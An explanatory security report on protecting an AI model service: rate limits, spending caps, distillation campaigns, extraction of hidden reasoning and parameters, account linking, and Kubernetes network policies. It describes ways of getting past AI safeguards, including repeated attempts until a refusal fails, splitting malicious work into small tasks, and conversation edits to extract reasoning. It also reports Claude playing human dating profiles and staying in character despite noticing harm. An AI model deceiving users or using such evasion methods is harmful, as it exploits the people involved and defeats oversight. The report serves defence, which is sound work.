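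Anthropic's rate limits are high for a small service. Its lowest standard tier allows 4,000 requests, 2 million input text tokens and 400,000 output text tokens a minute for Claude Opus 5.5. All 500 clients of the example service together use about 700,000 input and 350,000 output text tokens a minute. New organisations may start below these limits, and Anthropic raises them as the organisations build up a history. A client can reach the spending cap quickly while staying within the rate limits. At an assumed price of $10 per million output text tokens, a client that used the full 400,000 a minute would spend $500 in about two hours.

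### A burst across models and regions

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported a case in which an intruder sent a great many requests before a rate limit took effect. According to Shivam, in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, the intruder used a long-lived access key to enter a company's cloud account in May 2026. The cloud provider at first blocked him from using its AI models. He obtained temporary credentials, gave himself administrator permissions and, SiliconANGLE adds, submitted the form the provider requires before it unlocks the models. He then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before throttling slowed him down. Many of them appeared to come from customers he was reselling the access to.

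That is about 100,000 requests a minute, more than seven times the highest request limit that Anthropic publishes for any model. The intruder used several models in several regions, which may explain the high rate. If a provider allows 1,000 requests a minute for each model in each region, someone using ten models in ten regions can send 100,000 a minute. Some of his requests were small checks that the service was still available, and CrowdStrike gave no final bill, so the cost is hard to estimate from the number of requests.

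An overall limit per account would prevent this kind of addition. Bedrock has a daily token quota that covers all supported models, but a daily quota doesn't stop a two-minute burst. OpenAI also limits how fast traffic may grow and can refuse requests from a client that is within its other limits. It advises clients that have reached a million input text tokens a minute to increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes nearly three hours. Clients can switch off models and regions they don't use, but an intruder with administrator rights can switch them back on, so limits that only the provider can change are more useful here. Those limits must also cover the whole account, or an intruder can get around them by creating new service accounts.

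### Spending caps

Request limits alone would have done little in the Jet Night case, because the thief's calls were expensive but not unusually frequent. His calls per minute were about a quarter of the limit Anthropic sets for Claude Opus 5.5 on its lowest standard tier. A spending cap instead stops a client's usage once its bill reaches a set amount.

The bill may be out of date, however. The amount by which a client exceeds its cap is

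overshoot = spending rate × metering delay.

Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, announced spending caps for projects that use Google's models. Usage stops about ten minutes after a project reaches its cap, and clients have to pay for what they use in that time. The thief spent about $2,000 a minute, or $20,000 in ten minutes, so a $500 cap would have cut the loss from nearly $1 million to about $20,500.

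Most thieves are probably slower. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports on a small software company that, by its own account, usually spent $180 a month and was billed $82,314 for 48 hours. That is about $29 a minute, so a ten-minute delay in enforcing a spending cap would have let charges exceed it by less than $300. Delay matters mainly against the fastest thieves, and a rate limit helps by slowing their spending. Google also limits some accounts to $10 or $200 in any ten minutes, which holds the overshoot to about that amount if the limit takes effect promptly.

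The example service could avoid most of the delay by keeping its own running total in dollars in the shared counter store. Its gateway already counts text tokens, so it can reserve the highest possible price of each request, then replace that with the actual price when the answer is complete. The total may differ slightly from the final bill because of discounts or cached text, but it is seconds old instead of minutes. However, batch jobs and agent sessions, in which a model works through a long task, can exceed a project's cap, according to Google's *Billing*.

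Clients shouldn't rely on the default ceilings, because these rise automatically and aren't based on the client's normal usage. A company that spends $180 a month on Google's cloud has spent over $1,000 after six months. It then qualifies for a tier with a ceiling of at least $20,000 a month, more than a hundred times its usual bill. At OpenAI, $1,000 in payments qualifies a client for a ceiling of $200,000 a month. A client that sets its own cap at two or three times its normal bill is much better protected.

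Prepaid credit caps spending unless it reloads automatically without a limit. Google recommends automatic reloading, which buys new credit when the balance runs low, so that the client's service doesn't stop. A thief can spend the new credit too, but the client can cap the reloads by setting the monthly limit Google offers.

In March 2026, an attacker got a web application that a researcher had put online to reveal an API key belonging to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The attacker used the key for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000, according to METR (2026). ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* explains that the model's developer had given METR the credits for free and that METR had no way at the time to set a spending limit on a key. METR therefore had no bill that would have revealed the theft and no cap to stop it. The attacker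 spent about $20 a minute on average, slow enough that almost any cap would have worked with little overshoot. Companies that give staff unlimited access to a model should expect the same problem, because they don't receive an invoice for that use either.

A spending cap limits the bill by cutting off service. When a client reaches Anthropic's monthly ceiling, the API refuses its requests until the first day of the next month, unless the client obtains a higher limit. When a prepaid balance at Google reaches zero, every key in every project on that billing account stops working. Some attackers deliberately run up a victim's AI bill, which CrowdStrike calls "cost harvesting", and a victim with a cap may lose service instead of money. Separate caps for each product keep the other products running when one reaches its cap. An alert set up at half the cap gives the client time to revoke a misused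 key. ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* reports that Google recommends both alerts and caps.

### Repeated attempts

Limits also matter for misuse that depends partly on luck. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a model that nearly always refuses a harmful request may occasionally comply. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

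1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 1,000, this is 63%. A client with the 60-permit bucket can make 1,000 attempts in 16 minutes. If the service allowed 100 attempts a day, the chance would be 10% after one day and 50% after a week. The daily limit doesn't change *p*, but it gives the operator more time to notice.

The independence assumption rarely holds exactly. If an attacker repeatedly sends the same prompt to a model with little randomness, the attempts tend to fail together and the formula overstates the chance of success. If the attacker learns from each refusal and rewrites the prompt, *p* rises and the formula understates that chance. A serious attacker is more likely to rewrite the prompt, so an operator shouldn't treat the result as a worst case.

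In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) measure a related risk, that a model reproduces protected text from its training data. They rate a model by the number of queries any attacker would need on average, expressed as a power of two, so a rating of 20 means at least 2²⁰ queries, or about a million. Sending that many takes 12 days at one request a second, or almost six months at 6,000 a day. Some attackers will succeed much sooner because the rating is an average, and an attacker with many accounts can divide the time by the number of accounts.

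If the service records which prompts the model or a filter has refused, the gateway can limit refused prompts more strictly than ordinary requests. For example, it might slow a client down after 20 refusals in an hour. Most honest clients would never reach that number, but clients who test models for safety would, so they should be able to arrange an exception.

### Bursts, batch work and running costs

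A low limit affects some honest clients, such as those that send requests in bursts, before it affects a thief who spreads requests out. If a client sends 300 documents at once every morning, the 60-permit bucket accepts the first 60 immediately and the rest over four minutes, provided the client's program waits before retrying. A badly written program resends refused requests immediately, which makes the problem worse at OpenAI, where failed requests count towards the limit. OpenAI advises clients to wait at least as long as the refusal specifies. If it specifies no time, they should wait longer after each failure and add a small random delay, so that many programs don't all retry at the same moment.

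Frequent refusals also teach people to ignore them. METR's staff run large evaluations and were used to seeing spurious rate limit errors, which is one reason nobody noticed the thief. Its usage dashboard also didn't show refused requests to every user. An operator can set more sensible limits, at about twice each client's usage in its busiest minute and busiest day of the past few months. Clients who need more can ask for higher limits.

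A client with 100,000 documents to process would need almost 28 hours at one request a second, and raising its limit would also let anyone who stole its key send requests faster. Providers therefore offer a separate queue for batch work that can wait, and process it when they have capacity. Anthropic accepts up to 100,000 requests in one batch. OpenAI limits the number of input text tokens in the queue, and Google allows up to 100 batch requests to run at once. Operators need to monitor the queue closely because it is also convenient for copying a model. Even in its lowest standard tier, Anthropic allows 200,000 requests in the queue, twenty times the ten thousand answers in the distillation example.

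The limiter is cheap to run. The example service makes about 24 calls a second to the counter store, one to reserve and one to settle each request, and a small in-memory database can handle thousands. Two small instances, one as a spare, cost about $25 a month at Amazon's 2025 prices. Request limits take a day to set up if the gateway software already includes them, and reservations for text tokens and money may take another week. Support probably costs more in the long run. If 5% of the clients ask for a higher limit each month and each case takes 15 minutes to check, staff spend about six hours a month on them.

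## Copying and misuse spread over many accounts

Rate limits and spending caps restrict one client, project or organisation at a time. Someone who controls thousands of accounts can spread requests across them and keep each account far below its limit. AI companies reported many such operations in 2026. Most aimed to copy a model, but one ran a network of deceptive dating apps.

### Learning from another model's answers

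The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry group of large AI developers, describes distillation as a cheap way to transfer skills from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student" model. Developers routinely distill their own models. Distillation is illicit when the teacher's owner forbids it, usually in the terms of use.

A copier who can reach the teacher only through an API works roughly like this:

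1. He gathers prompts that cover the skill he wants, such as programming tasks.
2. He sends them to the teacher and stores the answers.
3. He discards bad answers, for example by running the code and checking whether it works.
4. He trains the student on the remaining pairs, adjusting its weights until it gives the teacher's answers a high probability.

For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer made up of the text tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ, the training reduces the loss

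−Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next text token. If that probability is 10%, the text token adds 2.3 to the loss, and at 90% it adds only 0.1. The student may differ from the teacher in size and design, and it resembles the teacher mainly on the kinds of prompts the copier collected. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the result depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power he has for training. The teacher's safeguards usually don't carry over.

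Copiers also use a teacher for other work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, in which the student tries many answers and learns from their scores. Other companies used Claude to write training tasks or clean data they had collected. The number of requests in a campaign therefore doesn't equal the number of training examples it produced.

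Copiers particularly want the reasoning text, the intermediate steps that many models write before they answer. It gives the student a worked solution instead of just a result. Most large providers now hide this text or show only a summary. Fear of distillation is probably why Google quickly stopped showing the full reasoning of its Gemini models, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

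### Recovering actual parameters

Researchers have also recovered some of a commercial model's real weights through its API, whereas distillation produces only an imitation. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka, Dvijotham et al., 2024) describes extracting the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. This layer converts the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. The attack also revealed the width of that internal state, 1,024 numbers for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. For the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers recovered only the width and estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost less than $2,000.

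The other layers, which hold most of what a model has learned, stayed hidden. If the example service's model had an internal state of 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 text tokens, its last layer would contain about 1 billion of its 70 billion weights, or 1.5%. A thief couldn't run the model with only the last layer's weights.

The attack worked because the APIs returned numerical information about the scores and let callers adjust them. OpenAI and Google responded by changing what their APIs returned and accepted. That was the right kind of remedy, since no sensible spending cap would stop a client from spending $20. The example service can leave out both features from the start, though some honest developers will miss the probabilities, which they use to judge a model's confidence in its answer.

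### How the proxies work

Companies that can't access a model under their own names often use a reseller proxy. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, for instance, so proxies there sell access through accounts opened elsewhere. These proxies are also called "transfer stations", a term used in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

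Anthropic reports that proxies open accounts with false identities and fake or stolen credit cards, and also use stolen API keys. They spread requests over accounts at the AI company and at cloud platforms that host the same models. When a provider bans one account, they replace it with another. One proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the accused companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, and their software automatically switches routes when a provider blocks one.

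Some proxies also save their customers' prompts and the model's answers, often without telling the customers, and sell the records to AI developers. Anthropic names the Chinese company SenseTime as a buyer. A developer that buys such records doesn't have to send the model any requests itself. The customers who wrote the prompts may have been using the model for their own work, so their traffic would look genuine. Anthropic also accuses MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of running its own proxy through a shell company that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

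According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One of these customers was an engineer at a large state-owned company, whose requests contained working credentials for the systems of several Chinese firms. A filter that looks for artificial prompts would be unlikely to stop such requests, because they are an engineer's genuine questions about code.

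### Averages far below any limit

The table divides the reported requests by the reported accounts. A request here is what Anthropic calls an exchange, meaning one prompt and its answer.

| Campaign, as the provider reports it | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax against Anthropic, reported in February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 in total |
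| Alibaba against Anthropic, at its daily peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | Under 860 in a day |
| Moonshot's relay to Anthropic, over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Under 60, or about 6 a day |
| Xiaomi against Anthropic, over 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 270, or 13 a day |
| Extraction attempts against OpenAI, over two days | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 4 |

A limit of 60 requests a minute allows 86,400 a day. At the peak, Alibaba's accounts averaged about 1% of that, less than half of what the average honest client of the example service sent.

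A few accounts could have been much busier than the average. But 35 accounts sending 86,400 requests each would have produced all 3 million, so at most about 35 of the 3,500 could have been running at the limit that day, and only if the rest sent almost nothing.

The same calculation gives the number of accounts a copier needs. If he wants *Q* answers a day and each account may send *L* requests a day, he needs at least

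*Q* / *L*

accounts. With a limit of 86,400 a day, 35 accounts are enough for 3 million answers. The stricter limit of 6,000 a day would require 500, and Alibaba allegedly had seven times as many. To slow its accounts down, a service would have to set the limit below about 860 a day, which would cut off the average client of the example service before the middle of its working day.

Few companies will face a copier of that size. Three million requests a day is three times the example service's total traffic, so its operator would notice the load first. A smaller copier is a more realistic worry. Collecting a million answers in 30 days at 100 a day per account would take 334 accounts. That would raise traffic by only 3%, but it would increase the number of clients by two thirds, which the operator ought to investigate. Collecting ten thousand answers would take only four accounts, and four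 new clients in a month would not look unusual.

Some campaigns send more requests through each account. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, rotated through 273 accounts in ten days. Anthropic also counted 770,609 exchanges over ten days in June, in one stage of Zhipu's operation. If the 273 accounts made all of them, each account averaged about 280 a day. That is still modest for a coding tool, which may send a request every few seconds while it works.

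### Who makes the claims, and who disputes them

The figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with the companies they accuse. In its February post, Anthropic also used its findings to argue for US export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. It attributed the campaigns "with high confidence" based on IP addresses, request metadata and other technical traces, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, which is fairly specific evidence, but outsiders can't check it without the account records.

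OpenAI was more cautious about a campaign it stopped in July 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the operators tried to extract hidden reasoning but didn't break the encryption or reach stored conversations. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI attributes a core group of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but doesn't know whether all the operators belonged to the same group. Related prompts came from more than 15,000 users in all. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI didn't say which models the operators targeted, how many of the users had links to Moonshot or how many attempts succeeded. The 16,000 requests in the table are therefore only known to be attempts.

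In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). Moonshot denied that month that K3 was the product of distillation. According to Tom's Hardware, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, wouldn't yet judge whether Moonshot had also copied his company's models in this way. Moonshot's denial came before Anthropic's September accusation that Moonshot passed customers' requests to Claude, so it doesn't answer that accusation. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked it about Anthropic's claims in October.

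The US government has sided with the American companies. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a White House memorandum of April 2026 that accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate industrial-scale campaigns. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, said that the Chinese government probably knew, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

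Parts of the advisory's timeline are hard to reconcile. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and it dates R1 to early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but it can't have used them for the original R1. The accusation may still be broadly true, but the error is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

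It is also hard to tell how much the copied answers contributed. In its February report, Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. At the example service's average of 1,500 text tokens each, that is about 225 million tokens, or 0.0015% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek says it trained V3. The exchanges could still have mattered in the last stages of training, where developers use far fewer examples. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to teach R1's skills to smaller models. So a campaign of this size can plausibly improve particular skills, but most of the model's training must come from other sources. Anthropic later attributed far more exchanges to Alibaba, over 151 million between May and July 2026.

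Some outside observers doubt that providers can stop this at all. One is Uren (2026), whose commentary on the Alibaba accusation is titled *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. His doubt is reasonable if a proxy's paying customers supply most of its traffic, because the proxy would then stay in business even if every distiller gave up.

### Four thousand dating profiles

Harmful use can be as hard to recognise from single requests as copying is. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that built more than 20 dating apps and advertised the profiles on them as human, although about three in four were characters played by Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these characters in conversation with at least 25,000 people. Users paid for further messages once they had used up their quota. The studio also hired real people for tasks Claude couldn't do,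 such as live video calls, which helped convince users who had become suspicious.

Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, an average of 117 a minute across the whole operation. The studio could have generated nearly all of them with two accounts limited to 60 a minute, but it used many throwaway accounts supplied through reseller proxies. The average character wrote about 36 messages a day, and the average user received about seven.

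The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-playing or companion app. No single exchange showed that the user was paying to continue or believed the character was a real person. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning noted the harm, for instance when a user mentioned a serious illness, but Claude stayed in character. A better filter on each message might have caught those few. The rest looked suspicious only when someone considered the thousands of similar characters, the payments and how the apps were presented together, and much of that evidence lay outside the API.

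People can also divide one harmful project into harmless-looking pieces. An Iranian spyware developer used free accounts in 16 organisations, each with a single user. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when he split the work into small tasks across later sessions. The limit on refused prompts, described earlier, wouldn't have counted those tasks because Claude didn't refuse them.

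One account can also serve many people. While investigating biological research, Anthropic found that one account was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them had drafted a grant application on viruses related to smallpox. Anthropic could ban the account but had no direct relationship with the people using it.

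### Checking identities

Providers can make accounts harder to get. Anthropic tightened its checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups in early 2026 because proxies exploited these account types most often. It can also ask existing users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans those who fail.

An identity check helps mainly by raising the price of each account. Suppose a proxy pays $2 to set up an unchecked account and $50 for one that passes the check with somebody else's documents. A stock of 3,500 accounts would cost $175,000 instead of $7,000, and the proxy would have to pay again whenever the provider banned them. A large AI company could afford this, but many smaller resellers probably couldn't.

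The checks don't help when a verified client's key is stolen or when the client resells its access. They also put off honest customers, some of whom lack suitable documents or don't want to give them to an AI company. A small service might reasonably check only new clients that ask for a high limit and clients whose traffic looks odd.

### Linking accounts

Fraudulent accounts often have something in common. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and coordinated their timing. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

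A service can look for such groups in four steps:

1. It records a few features of each account, such as the payment card, the network address, the sign-up time and the hours when it sends requests.
2. It draws a link between two accounts whenever they share enough of these features.
3. It treats all accounts connected through a chain of links as one group.
4. It adds up the group's requests and applies a limit to the total.

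Under a group limit of 6,000 requests a day, 3,500 linked accounts together could send no more requests than a single client could. But the links have to be reliable. Two strangers may share a network address because they work in the same building or use the same mobile operator, and their accounts would then count as one.

The number of false links grows roughly with the square of the number of clients, because any two clients can be linked by accident. The example service's 500 clients form 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs. If a feature links one unrelated pair in a thousand, the service will find about 125 false links, or half a link per client on average, which is manageable. With 5,000 clients, the average client would have five false links, and if these fell at random, chains of them would join over 99% of the clients into a single group. Requiring two independent matches, each with a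 one-in-a-thousand chance, would reduce the expected number of false links from about 12,500 to about 12.

Attackers try to remove the features their accounts share. Anthropic reports that Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second one. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a link between two accounts doesn't establish who sent the prompts and may show only that the accounts use the same proxy.

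Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, instead of banning them one by one. This gives the operator fewer chances to learn which accounts Anthropic has recognised, but it also leaves those accounts running during the investigation. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, which suggests that a single large ban doesn't stop the misuse.

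No provider sees all of a proxy's accounts, because proxies spread their requests over several companies. Anthropic and OpenAI share technical traces of the campaigns with other AI developers, and the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend extending this sharing to cloud platforms and to services that route requests between models. The agencies also suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with more use than one person could produce. A small service can check for both signs in its billing data.

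### Recognising the traffic

A classifier, a program trained to sort requests into types, can screen for the prompts that distillers send. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for careful data analysis with complete reasoning. Such a prompt is unremarkable on its own, but the pattern is much clearer when hundreds of accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all of them requests for the same narrow skill.

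A simple version compares the wording of prompts. It splits each prompt into overlapping five-word sequences, then divides the number of sequences two prompts share by the number that appear in either. If one prompt has 80 sequences, another has 90 and they share 70, the similarity is 70 / (80 + 90 − 70) = 70%. Popular programming tools send the same long instructions for every user, so the service has to exclude these before comparing prompts. A distiller can also lower the score cheaply by having a model rewrite his prompts.

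The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic's newer system has two stages and a false positive rate below 0.1%. Even a rate this low can produce many false flags, because a service handles so many legitimate requests. Suppose a copier sends 1,000 of the example service's million daily requests, and a classifier catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. It would flag 900 of the copier's requests and 999 legitimate ones, so more than half the flags would be wrong.

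Suspending an account after a single flag would not work under these assumptions, because an average client with 2,000 requests a day would have an 86% chance of at least one false flag every day. The service could instead look at the share of an account's requests that are flagged. That share would average 0.1% for honest clients and 90% for an account used only for copying. A threshold of 5% would easily separate the two, although a proxy that mixes in enough ordinary requests could get below it.

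Anthropic also limits use by persistent abusers and charges for blocked queries, so an attacker pays for each failed attempt. Honest developers may also have to pay when the classifier blocks their requests by mistake, unless they can get the charge reversed. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of text tokens of traffic from malicious networks. A small company would find it harder to turn away revenue, especially if a suspicious account were among its largest clients.

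### Protecting the reasoning text

Hiding the reasoning lets the provider keep selling answers while withholding much of what makes them useful for training. But a model may need its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI therefore returns the reasoning to the client in encrypted form, and the client sends it back with the next request. The encryption should prevent the client from reading it.

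Attackers still found ways to make models reveal their hidden reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, an August 2026 paper by independent researchers, reported recovering it from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. After the three companies acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks. OpenAI also closed a route to reading another user's encrypted reasoning, and it now checks streamed text that might expose reasoning before releasing it. It has yet to extend these protections to copies of its models hosted by partners.

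Anthropic shows a summary instead of the full reasoning. With Claude Fable 5.1, it also stopped new API accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation that contains hidden reasoning, because attackers used such edits to extract it. As a result, honest developers who want to shorten a long conversation or correct an earlier instruction may have to start again. Without the full reasoning, they also have a harder time finding out why a model made a mistake.

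Anthropic said on 12 October 2026 that these and other measures had cut the harvested data by 90% to 99%. The figure covers the reasoning text tokens that distillers extracted, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It excludes ordinary answers, which copiers can also train on. Anthropic also can't count extraction it hasn't noticed, which would make the reduction look larger than it was. The range is wide, since a 90% cut lets out ten times as much data as a 99% cut.

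OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a November test in which automated attackers tried to recover the reasoning a model had produced for an earlier prompt, adapting their approach as they went. On average, 54.0% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OpenAI used six attacker models, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report. Both the model and its safeguards changed, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

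The companies' own measurements can't be compared, because Anthropic estimated how much real distillers obtained, while OpenAI tested how often simulated ones succeeded. A fall in the success rate from 54.0% to 0.2% cuts the number of successes by a factor of 270 for the same number of attempts. At those rates, 16,000 attempts would produce 8,640 successes before the change and 32 afterwards, far too few for someone who needs many thousands of examples.

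The average success rate in a test matters less to someone who is still looking for a method, because a technique that works once may work again until the provider finds and blocks it. Anthropic describes a laboratory that tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the laboratory built a larger campaign on those that worked. The average is therefore a poor guide to how long the defence will last.

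The benefit of protecting reasoning is also less certain than the companies' efforts might suggest. OpenAI trained two versions of the same student model on programming and defensive security tasks, one with the teacher's exact reasoning and the other with the summaries that users normally see. The first version generally did better at security tasks after the initial training. After further reinforcement learning, it stayed ahead only with the most computing power tested for answering, and fell behind with less, OKDIARIO reports. A student model can evidently learn quite a lot from summaries and final answers.

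There is some evidence from real campaigns that safeguards can protect a model, though the copying may move to other models. Zhipu first tried to copy the security skills of Anthropic's Fable model, but Fable's safeguards degraded the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged their safeguards weaker.

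### Making the answers worse for training

A provider can also alter the model's answers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a method that changes how a model chooses each token, so that its reasoning still leads to useful answers but makes poor training material. In one experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the original model (the teacher) scored 72%, and a second model (the student) trained on its normal outputs scored 52%. With the altered outputs, the teacher lost about 4 percentage points and the student fell to as low as 40%.

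Making the teacher's choices more random also lowered its score by about 4 points, but the student still scored 52%, so randomness alone doesn't explain the method's effect. If each question had four possible answers, guessing would score 25%, and the method would have cut the student's lead over guessing substantially, from 27 points to 15. The student still learned something. The method also limited distillation on two sets of mathematics problems.

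If the provider changed answers for every client, a loss of 4 points would mean 40,000 more wrong answers per million questions of this kind, nearly all of them going to honest clients. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly changing answers only for suspected distillers. That spares most clients, but those suspected by mistake get worse answers without knowing it and may use them in their products. If they were banned instead, they could complain. The agencies also report that the accused companies have systems to check the quality of what they collect, partly to detect such countermeasures.

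A small service that sells its model's answers to businesses would probably gain more from a few days' work on account controls than from altering its outputs. It could limit clients to 100 requests a day during their first month, with exceptions for those it has checked. A copier who wanted 10,000 answers in one day would then need 100 accounts, and an alert on unusual numbers of sign-ups would have a fair chance of catching him. If he were willing to wait a month, he would need only four accounts.

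## Kubernetes network policies

API keys, rate limits and account checks work at the gateway. An intruder who gets into the cluster another way, such as through a flaw in a monitoring tool, can bypass them and send prompts directly to the model pods, leaving no entry in the invocation log. He can also try to copy the weights out. Network policies restrict which connections each pod can open and accept, so they limit what he can reach from the first pod he compromises.

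### Open by default

By default, a pod can connect to every other pod in the cluster and to any address on the internet. According to *Inside Job* (Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2025), this flat network makes it easier to move older applications to the cloud. It also makes it easier for an attacker to move from one machine to the next, which is called lateral movement.

Bufalino and colleagues installed 287 open-source applications from six organisations in a Kubernetes cluster and found 634 network misconfigurations, including missing network policies. They assumed an attacker who controls a single container and has no special privileges. In Concourse, a program that builds and tests software, such an attacker could send commands to the machines that run the builds, start containers there and edit running jobs. The researchers demonstrated this attack themselves, and developers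 fixed problems in more than thirty applications in response to the findings.

### What a policy does

A network policy belongs to one namespace, a named division of the cluster, and selects pods there by their labels, which are name-value pairs that operators attach. *Network Policies*, the official Kubernetes documentation for version 1.36, defines the effect separately for ingress (incoming connections) and egress (outgoing connections). A pod accepts all incoming connections until a policy selects it for ingress, and then it accepts only those that at least one such policy allows. Egress works the same way, and replies on a permitted connection are always allowed.

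Policies can only add to what other policies allow. If one policy lets the gateway reach the model pods and another lets a monitoring tool reach them, both can connect, and the order of the policies makes no difference. If the sending pod is isolated for egress and the receiving pod is isolated for ingress, the sender's egress rules and the receiver's ingress rules must both allow the connection.

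The `policyTypes` field states which directions of traffic a policy covers. If a policy omits this field, it always covers ingress, but it covers egress only if it has egress rules. This default often causes trouble because a policy with only egress rules then also blocks all incoming traffic to the selected pods.

Kubernetes stores network policies, but the network plugin, which connects pods to the network, enforces them. If the plugin doesn't support policies, the cluster still accepts them without an error, but they have no effect. Flannel is one such plugin. The cloud platform Virtuozzo used it by default up to Kubernetes 1.29 and then switched to Cilium, which does enforce policies, according to Virtuozzo's *Using network policies in Kubernetes*. On the large clouds, enforcement can depend on a setting. *Kubernetes Network Policies*, a guide on a personal website, says that Google's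 Kubernetes service needs either its policy option or a newer networking mode, and that Microsoft's requires customers to choose a policy engine when they create the cluster. The guide also describes teams that spent days looking for errors in correct policies on clusters that ran Flannel.

### Policies for the example service

Suppose the gateway and the model pods run in a namespace called `serving` and carry the labels `app: gateway` and `app: model`. The model listens on port 8000. The weights store has a private address in the company's own network, 10.20.0.15. The first policy blocks everything:

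```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: default-deny-all
  namespace: serving
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes:
  - Ingress
  - Egress
```

The first two lines identify the object as a network policy, and the next three give its name and namespace. The empty braces after `podSelector` match every pod in the namespace, including any added later. The policy covers both incoming and outgoing traffic and lists no permitted connections, so on its own it would block all traffic and take the service offline.

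The second policy opens what the model pods need:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: model
  namespace: serving
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: model
  policyTypes:
  - Ingress
  - Egress
  ingress:
  - from:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: gateway
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 8000
  egress:
  - to:
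    - ipBlock:
        cidr: 10.20.0.15/32
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 443
```

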